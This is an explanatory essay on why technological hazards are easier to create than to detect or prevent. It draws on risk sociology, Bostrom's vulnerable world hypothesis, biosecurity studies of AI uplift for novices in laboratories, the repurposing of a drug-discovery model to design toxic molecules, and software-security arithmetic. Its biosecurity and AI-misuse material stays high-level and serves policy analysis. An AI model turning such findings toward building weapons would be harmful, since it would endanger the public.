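# Why technological hazards are easier to create than to detect and prevent

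## The argument and where it comes from

A technological hazard is a human-made thing, method or piece of knowledge that can cause serious harm, intended or not. Examples include toxic industrial chemicals, engineered viruses, flaws in common software and some abilities of AI models. Writers in sociology, technology policy, computer security and philosophy have argued that creating such hazards is easier than detecting them and preventing the damage. If they are right, a society can grow richer and more inventive while its protection against these hazards falls further behind, without anyone choosing this.

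The risk from a hazard combines how likely it is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk in roughly the same way. A deadly virus in a well-guarded freezer is a grave hazard but a fairly small risk. Many hazards are also dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes, so banning them would also give up some benefits. A society's defensive capacity is the people, money, tools and time it has available to find, fix or withstand hazards.

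The argument itself is short.

1. To create a hazard, one actor has to succeed once.
2. To prevent the harm, someone has to detect the hazard, enough people have to agree to act, and a defence has to cover every route to the harm before anyone takes one.
3. Nobody can un-invent a hazard, so each new one adds to the stock.
4. So, other things equal, hazards accumulate faster than protection.

These claims fail in some cases. A lone actor cannot build an atomic bomb. A company can often fix its own software without asking anyone. A vaccine can make a virus far less dangerous even though people still know how the virus works.

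Prevention looks hard on this account mainly because several steps must all succeed. If detection, agreement, coverage and timing each had an independent 90% chance of success, all four would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The numbers are only illustrative, and in practice the steps affect each other, since early detection leaves more time to agree.

The weakest part of the argument is the step to its conclusion, which depends a good deal on the condition "other things equal". Hazards may arrive one at a time, but a single protection sometimes works against many of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a burst of very fast technological progress would raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. It also lists protections that technology supplies, such as systems for tracking new pathogens and germ-killing far-ultraviolet light in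 indoor spaces. This light would work against many viruses, including ones that nobody has made yet.

### Effort, information and agreement

People who say that attack is easier than defence may have any of three asymmetries in mind, and they often run them together.

One difference is how much work each side has to do. In cyber operations, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), producing possible attacks often takes less effort than checking that each patch works, and an attacker needs only one weak spot, while a defender must secure a large and varied system. The defender's work grows with the size of that system much more than the attacker's does.

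One successful attack shows that a system can be broken, but a defender has to claim that a method withstands every attack tried so far. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that such claims are harder to validate and that a later attack can overturn them. The creator of a hazard also may not need to understand it. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. It did contribute, the yield was 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

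The asymmetry of agreement is that a creator needs nobody else's consent, while a preventer may need the consent of nearly everyone who could create the same thing. Ladish (2020), in *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*, argues that in the long run it isn't enough for 90 per cent of creators to avoid dangerous areas. He also notes a difference in reward, since everyone can name famous inventors but hardly anyone can name a risk analyst who stopped a dangerous technology.

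The asymmetry of effort and the problem of agreement can occur separately. A firm that patches its own product faces the first but doesn't need anyone else to agree. Governments have understood what nuclear weapons do since 1945 but have had difficulty agreeing on what to do about them. The two problems need different remedies. Cheaper scanning tools help an overworked security team, but they don't help a state whose rivals won't sign a treaty.

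### Manufactured risk and the dilemma of control

The sociological part of the argument goes back to the 1980s, when the German sociologist Ulrich Beck coined the term "risk society". In *Living and coping with world risk society*, Beck (2011) writes that modern societies spend more and more of their attention on risks of their own making. His leading example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of chemicals that manufacturers used as coolants. In 1974, about 45 years after the discovery of CFCs, the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer. Beck writes that no one could have suspected the danger when chemists developed the coolants.

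The argument's vocabulary comes from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, whose *Risk and Responsibility* (1999) distinguishes external risk from manufactured risk. External risk covers events such as sickness and disablement, which strike individuals without warning but happen regularly enough across a population for insurers to draw up tables. Manufactured risk comes from the progress of science and technology, and there is little historical experience from which to calculate it. Giddens observes that people even dispute whether the newer risks exist.

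The sociologists Giddens and Beck give little support to the claim that hazards are accumulating. Giddens says that a risk society is not intrinsically more dangerous than earlier ones. In his account, life in the Middle Ages was full of hazards, but people did not aspire to control the future. Beck considers it irrelevant whether the modern world is objectively safer. Their work does support the claim that there is an asymmetry of information. Societies learned to handle fire and shipwreck from the record of past harms, but that record is a poor guide to a substance or machine that is ten years old.

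David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, added the element of time in 1980. His dilemma, quoted in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), is that early in a technology's life people could control it, but they don't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains why. Young technologies are still changing, and their effects only show once people have built them, sold them in quantity and worked them into social and economic life, which also makes them hard to remove.

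Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised keeping several technical options open and preferring designs that people can correct cheaply, such as many small units rather than a few very large ones. They also complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work. Bengio and colleagues describe a very similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

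The dilemma fits CFCs well because people wanted them, and adoption made them expensive to control. It fits less well when a hazard can arise without any customers, which is the case philosophers have focused on.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known treatment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

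His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. Stated more exactly: if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

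- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intervene reliably enough to stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- Limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where states see vital security interests at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would act to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

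He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks the evidence does not justify confidence that it is false.

The main thought experiment behind the argument is Bostrom's "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a bomb could have been made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular arrangement.

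In this version of history, Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions. He won't persuade many of them without explaining why, but explaining would spread the knowledge he wants to contain. Either way, physics keeps advancing, and before long any inventive science student can work out what he knows.

Bostrom then supposes that Szilard has more success than anyone could expect. Szilard wins over Einstein, and together they convince the American government, as they did in fact. The real government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could, but in this scenario it bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. It can't explain the ban in detail without revealing the secret. Physicists barred from their field speculate about the danger, and some guess correctly. One of them tells colleagues to impress them, someone who opposes the ban publishes the method,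 and scientists in other countries discover it for themselves. The government could instead try to confiscate the ingredients, but no civilisation can do without metal, and pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for years. The political will for such measures would probably come only after a few cities had been destroyed.

It would not take many people to bring this about. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter, which in a world of eight billion means more than eight thousand people. He estimates that halving this group would cut the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be, and the number of willing people needed for disaster could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude.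 If that uncertainty spans four powers of ten, halving the group covers under 8 per cent of the range, since a halving is about 0.3 of a power of ten.

The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still cause a catastrophe. If a five-person team needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if that team could spend the year making a biological agent able to kill billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

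Bostrom's thought experiment assumes an easy method of mass destruction and shows what would follow, so it can't show that such a method exists. Nuclear history points partly the other way, since nine states have nuclear weapons but, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one. The obstacle to building a bomb is the fissile material, not the energy. Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a kilotonne of explosive yield corresponds to roughly $50,000 of wholesale electricity, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Fissile material is therefore a chokepoint, a scarce input or small set of suppliers through which anyone creating the hazard must pass. Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario in effect removes that chokepoint.

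### Recipes for ruin

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, inexpensive, easy-to-follow recipe that would let an individual or small group, with typical education and resources, do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that people will eventually find some if discovery continues under present institutions, but he admits that he can't fully argue for this judgement in writing, partly because a convincing public argument would itself be hazardous.

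He first thought that the existence of such recipes depended on physics and the current state of technology. He now thinks it also depends on chance circumstances. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm in another that has immunity. The order of inventions also matters, since long-range missiles are less dangerous in a world that already has an effective missile shield.

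Nielsen illustrates how hard a recipe could be to notice by imagining a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen to keep burning. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to start such a fire could burn everything in its path, and until then the danger would have seemed absurd. The example suggests that ignorance is a poor form of safety, but it isn't evidence of how likely Earth is to have a comparable hazard.

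Nielsen also names the opposing view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable, even with policing and governance as limited as they are now. He suspects that which view people find natural depends on their training, with physicists and chemists readier than economists to believe that the physical world holds large surprises. In an exchange that Ladish published beneath his essay, the economist Robin Hanson said that Ladish's assumption that continued progress will turn up something fatal was "quite out of line with our prior experience with tech". Ladish agreed, and appealed to the history of evolution instead. One reader of the same essay doubted Bostrom's urn analogy, arguing that research is more targeted than a blind draw and that a basement weapons project would set off alarms through its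 purchases or energy use. Bostrom concedes part of this, saying that a more realistic urn would hold balls whose texture gives some clue to their colour.

### A claim about typical costs

The argument describes a general tendency, and preventing a hazard can sometimes be easier than creating it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that giving useful warning about a class of threats is often easier than working out in detail how to create one. A warning does not stop a threat by itself, but it can reduce the defender's ignorance.

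Direct contests give mixed results too. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents to attack and defend computer systems in live competitions. Its stricter measures counted a defence as successful only if the service stayed available. On those measures, the defenders' success rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which attackers gained initial access, so the expected advantage for attackers did not appear. This does not prove that the rates were equal, and a contest leaves out much of what slows real defenders down, such as staged patching and software dependencies.

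The argument concerns what military scholars have long called the offence-defence balance, which compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cautions that a favourable balance helps only defenders who spend the money, and that almost any attacker has the advantage against a defender who spends nothing.

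## How easy it is to create a hazard

The argument's first premise is that only one actor has to succeed, and only once. How hard that is depends greatly on whether people create the hazard by accident, as a by-product of something useful, or on purpose. Most public worry is about deliberate creation, but the evidence that creating a hazard is easy is weakest for those cases.

### Accidents and by-products

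In 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus more lethal while trying to turn it into a contraceptive for mice, a serious farm pest in Australia. The altered virus killed even some mice of a kind that normally survives mousepox and some that the scientists had vaccinated. Mousepox isn't known to infect people, so the virus itself posed little danger to them. The hazard was the knowledge of how to alter it, because a similar change might have a similar effect on related viruses that do infect people. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites the accident as a sign that biologists are gradually learning to engineer traits such as lethality and immune evasion.

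The scientists meant no harm and created the hazard by accident, at no cost beyond what they were already spending. They had a staffed laboratory and years of training in virology, and someone without a laboratory could not have had this accident. Vetting people for bad motives won't prevent such accidents, which should become more common as more people do advanced work.

A hazard can also come with a product that works as intended. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can ever separate them. Nielsen's own example is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. Selling a useful product is probably the cheapest way to create a hazard, because customers pay for it. The companies that made CFCs, which damaged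 the ozone layer, recovered their costs from people who wanted refrigerators.

Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used a machine-learning model to propose new drugs. The model predicted toxicity so that chemists could avoid it. For a Swiss conference on the misuse of science, they had it propose toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it produced about 40,000 that it scored as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons and many new molecules. The team reported this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) and admitted that they had not considered misuse before the conference invited them.

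The usual reply is that a proposed molecule still has to be made. The team made none of them. The scores were predictions, and some of the molecules may be unstable, less toxic than predicted or impossible to produce. Anyone who wanted to make one would need a workable synthesis, the ingredients, and the equipment and skill to survive the work. The model made design easy, but design had not been the main obstacle for most people. Chemical weapons were in the scientific literature long before 2022, and a list of new candidates is of little use to someone who can't make the old ones.

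### What has become cheaper

The price of reading DNA has fallen further than almost any other price in technology. Sequencing a human-sized genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. That is a roughly 180,000-fold fall, or a factor of 1.8 a year. The price of writing DNA has fallen more slowly. Companies charged several dollars per base pair (one "letter" of the sequence) in the early 2000s and less than ten cents by the late 2010s.

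These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that hazards are easy to create. The price of sequencing fell the most, but cheap sequencing helps defenders at least as much as attackers, since public health laboratories use it to identify and track pathogens. Synthesis matters more to someone trying to create a hazard, but a length of DNA is not a working virus, and many suppliers screen orders.

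*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that continued, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years (1,000 ÷ 13²). So high prices will not keep a given level of AI help out of ordinary people's reach for long. The estimate does not measure how useful that help is in a laboratory.

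Comparisons of total cost also favour the attacker. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a summary of work by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, puts the cost of synthesising a pathogen at perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars and the cost of vaccines, stockpiles and response systems in the billions. But even the smaller sum is well beyond the "typical resources" in Nielsen's definition of a recipe for ruin, and it doesn't buy the ability to do the work.

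### Materials, skill and Aum Shinrikyo

Even someone with a simple bomb design needs fissile material, which is hard to get. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published the remarks, at least two people worked out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, and Nielsen thinks this may be because fissile material is hard to obtain. International inspections can focus on that material and don't need to cover most of physics.

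Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that biological threats start from naturally abundant materials and that people can work on them with common laboratory equipment. They consider skill one of the main remaining barriers.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the standard example of a group with intent, money and people. It began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. After failing to win political power in 1990, its leaders set out to cause the apocalypse they had predicted. They started chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium.

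The uranium project produced no weapon, and the biological attacks caused no known deaths. The chemical programme did kill people, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Nielsen puts the total at dozens killed and thousands affected. He nonetheless calls the chemical and biological efforts "especially successful", citing the historian Charles Townshend's statement that police found enough nerve gas to kill over four million people. That seems too generous to the biological effort. Even the chemical attacks killed a few dozen people rather than four million, which suggests that it is much harder to use a toxic substance on that scale than to have it.

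One cult is a small sample, and its failures are about thirty years old. Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop today. Whether he is right depends largely on tacit knowledge, meaning skills and insights that are hard to write down or teach because they rely on personal experience or muscle memory.

### How much of a barrier is skill?

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue that people rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They object that the term covers everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, learning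 to adapt it to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose new kinds of failure takes years. They accept expert judgement as a legitimate barrier but object to treating basic laboratory skill as one, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022 alone.

The degree figure shows that the skills are common among people who had teachers. It is weaker evidence of what someone could do alone and in secret. Still, Jia and colleagues are surely right that the difficulty of acquiring these skills can't be the main thing keeping everyone safe, since hundreds of thousands of people already have them. Something else must keep those people from doing harm, such as not wanting to.

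AI could make hazards easier to create by taking the place of a teacher. Researchers call the resulting improvement in what people can do "uplift" and usually measure it against what people can do with the internet alone.

### Trials of AI help for novices

AI helps novices a great deal with written biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave difficult problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked entirely on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. When they could use AI, they could choose from models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They were about four times as accurate with AI as without it (4.16, 95% CI 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests that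 had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

Laboratory results have been much less dramatic. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, mostly from the research group Active Site, ran the largest trial, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mainly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks modelled stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants received goals but no instructions.

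The AI group could use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, chiefly the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 series and o3, without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology questions. GPT-5 was also available for the last two weeks.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is far from statistically significant. The AI group tended to do somewhat better on single tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, which is just short of the usual threshold for significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

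The trial's results are consistent with either no effect or a doubling, but a fivefold effect looks unlikely for these models and these users. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The task was also easier than a real attempt in some respects, since nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the stages into one project. But someone working outside the trial could take longer than eight weeks.

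The low completion rates surprised specialists too. In a survey, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had forecast rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. One reason to expect higher rates was that o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as the evaluation group METR (2026) points out. But experts write those questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see someone doing the work.

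Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The paper reports that the totals after a second attempt were four with o1 and three with only the internet, although its description of the internet group adds up to two. Staff helped participants who got stuck. The results are consistent with o1 helping somewhat, but ten people are too few to establish that it did.

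Company trials follow a similar pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares trials, including an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. The comparison also includes a controlled trial, combined with expert testing, in which Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70.

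### Do newer models change the picture?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis of the Active Site trial by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. It focused on a task that begins with a choice people can make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 finished the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%.

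So bad advice caused a good part of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. The 41% may be somewhat too high, since people who chose correctly were perhaps more able in general. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems reasonable, but no such trials have been reported yet.

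Britain's AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet. Its internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. The first finding is about writing a procedure, so it is more comparable to the results of Zhang and colleagues than to Active Site's completion rates.

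The newest AI models still have trouble with expert judgement, which is at the far end of the scale that Jia and colleagues describe, where people need years of practice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026) tested five AI agents on what to do next in 20 real decisions taken from laboratory records. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. One-sentence hints improved the answers, so the models apparently had much of the knowledge but didn't use it. Professional scientists report something similar. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

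Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to Bengio and colleagues. Direct evidence on newer models is only starting to appear. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection published its *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

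In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely. Almost all the laboratory evidence is about individual novices, who may be the wrong people to focus on. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors gain mainly information and remain limited by physical work, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to use what they learn.

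### When creation is easy

The chance that someone succeeds in creating a hazard depends on how many people try and how likely each of them is to succeed. If 1,000 people try independently and each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Falling costs mostly raise the number of people who could try. Scarce materials and missing skills keep each person's chance low, especially when the work has many stages. In the Active Site trial, more than half of each group grew cells, but only about one person in seventeen completed all three core tasks.

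A hazard is easy to create, then, when the materials are common, the method is short or works despite mistakes, and failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* lists tolerance for failure among the attacker's advantages, and Aum failed repeatedly and tried again. That advantage shrinks if a failed attempt uses up a scarce material or attracts police attention. It also helps the creator if the hazard can spread by itself, like a virus or malicious software, because a small success is then enough.

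Malicious software often meets all of these conditions. An atomic bomb does not, because its materials are hard to obtain even for someone who knows how to design one. A dangerous pathogen falls in between. The materials are common and it can spread by itself, but creating it takes long work that leaves little room for error. AI is making that work easier, at a rate nobody has measured well. Harmful products sold openly hardly need to meet the conditions, since their makers have laboratories, money and permission, and usually don't know that they are creating a hazard.

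## Why showing that no danger exists takes more work than creating one

The designers of the programming language Rust promise that code written in its "safe" part will never use memory that the program has already released. In December 2026, Anthropic reported a five-line program that breaks this promise. Its model Claude found the flaw in the compiler (the software that turns Rust into machine code) after researchers asked it to prove that the promise holds. The flaw had been there for more than seven years (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*). The five-line program was enough to disprove the promise, but all the safe Rust that developers wrote in those years could not have proved it true.

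One example is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but proving that none exists requires checking every case or finding an argument that covers them all. This difference is a large part of why defenders have more work than attackers.

### Checking one flaw and ruling out all flaws

One objection is that checking is usually easier than creating. A sudoku may take an hour to complete, but anyone can check the solution in a minute. If the same were true of hazards, defenders would have the easier job.

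Defenders have the easier job once someone has shown them the hazard. If a researcher reports that a certain file crashes a program, the developers can open the file and see. But defenders usually want to know whether any such file exists. Showing that none does is like showing that a half-filled sudoku has no solution, because someone has to try all the possibilities or work out why they must all fail. Testing can reveal a crash, but a program that has run well on a million files may still crash on the next one.

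Even a single suspected flaw can be hard to check if nobody has written down what the program is supposed to do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about software that breaks unwritten rules about its behavior, such as a shop's website that pays the same refund twice. Automated tools mostly look for crashes and similar failures, so they rarely find such bugs. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. According to Faisal, the two best were having the model review the code and having it attempt an informal proof that the code is correct. Each place where the proof fails points to a possible bug, so trying to show that code has no flaws is also a good way to find them.

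### Anderson's million bugs

The best-known attempt to quantify this asymmetry is *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. He supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. In his example, Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to find Paddy's bugs before Paddy does. With the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, Brian has 10 million hours of testing a year.

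With a million bugs that each turn up once in a billion hours, a tester finds some bug about every 1,000 hours (10⁹ ÷ 10⁶). Paddy therefore finds about one bug a year, while Brian finds about 10,000 (10⁷ ÷ 10³). That is 1% of all the bugs, so there is about a 1% chance that Paddy's bug is among them.

The paper instead reports 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance. Those figures would be right if Brian had 100 million hours a year, but Anderson gives him only 10 million. The error overstates the defender's chances, so correcting it makes the argument stronger.

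| | Printed in Anderson's paper | From Anderson's own inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs Brian finds in a year | 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| Chance that they include Paddy's bug | 10% | about 1% |
| Chance that Brian has found that bug after ten years | "he will find it" | about 9.5% |

The last figure is 1 − e^(−0.1), because Brian has 100 million hours in ten years, a tenth of the average time needed to find a given bug. To have a 95% chance of finding Paddy's bug, he would need about 3 billion hours, or 300 years at his current rate, while Paddy finds another bug every year.

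The example depends heavily on the assumption that every bug is equally hard to find. In real software, some are much easier to find than others, and an attacker with little time will mostly find the easy ones, which the defender has probably found too. If Paddy's bug took 10 million hours to find on average, Brian would have a 63% chance of finding it within a year and would almost certainly find it within ten. Anderson's numbers are therefore close to the worst case for a defender, in which there are very many flaws and all are equally hard to find.

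Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* raises a practical objection to the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. Gaynor argues that the saying treats finding and fixing bugs as a security team's only job and suggests that anything short of perfection is worthless. Gaynor is right that Brian has other options, such as keeping the list of informers on a separate machine or watching for intruders who have already got in. These measures can make Paddy's bug much less useful, but Brian still can't tell from them whether Paddy has one.

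Anderson considers three ways out of this problem. One is that only 1% of the bugs may matter for security, so Paddy would need about 100 volunteers, or would have to trade information with other attackers, to find one useful bug a year. Anderson thinks this helps the defender only a little. Those 100 people, working 1,000 hours each, would still do only a hundredth of Brian's testing, and the chance that Brian had already found any particular bug would still be 1%.

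A more promising approach is to remove many bugs with a single fix. If half of the critical bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, a new compiler might get rid of them all. Later programming languages developed this idea further. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) explains that a language's compiler can reject any program that might break a rule all programs should follow, such as using memory safely. Rust does this for memory, apart from flaws in the compiler like the one Claude found. No language can do it for a rule specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once", unless somebody states the rule.

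Anderson's remaining suggestion is to make the security-critical part of a system so small that testers can find all its bugs. This is mathematically possible, but he doubted that software companies would do it soon, because it would make applications harder to write and so make a company's platform less attractive to developers.

### What a clean test record shows

Testers who find no failures have learned something, and a simple formula shows how much. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone tries it, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the value of p for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

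(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the "rule of three", means that after n trials with no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A product that completes three hundred trials without a failure may still fail as often as 1 time in 100. To show that a product fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million uses without a failure. Few testing programmes are that large, but many products are used on that scale. A product that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion uses.

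*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they were at least as safe, driverless cars would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation uses only the human death rate, so it doesn't measure how safe driverless cars are.

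The test is shortest if the cars cause no deaths. If they caused one, the multiplier would rise from 3 to about 4.7 and the required distance to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to measure the cars' death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe 96 deaths, since (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96. If that rate were similar to human drivers', observing that many deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

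Common harms are far easier to rule out than rare ones. Human drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would show that self-driving cars did no worse. Rare and severe dangers, which people most want to rule out, require the most evidence.

The formula also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes during the trials. Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND argument, points this out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A car company that updates its software every month can't simply add up the miles from before and after each update. Kalra and Paddock's figures are for people who rely on the driving record alone. Someone with other evidence, such as about how the brakes work, may need fewer miles.

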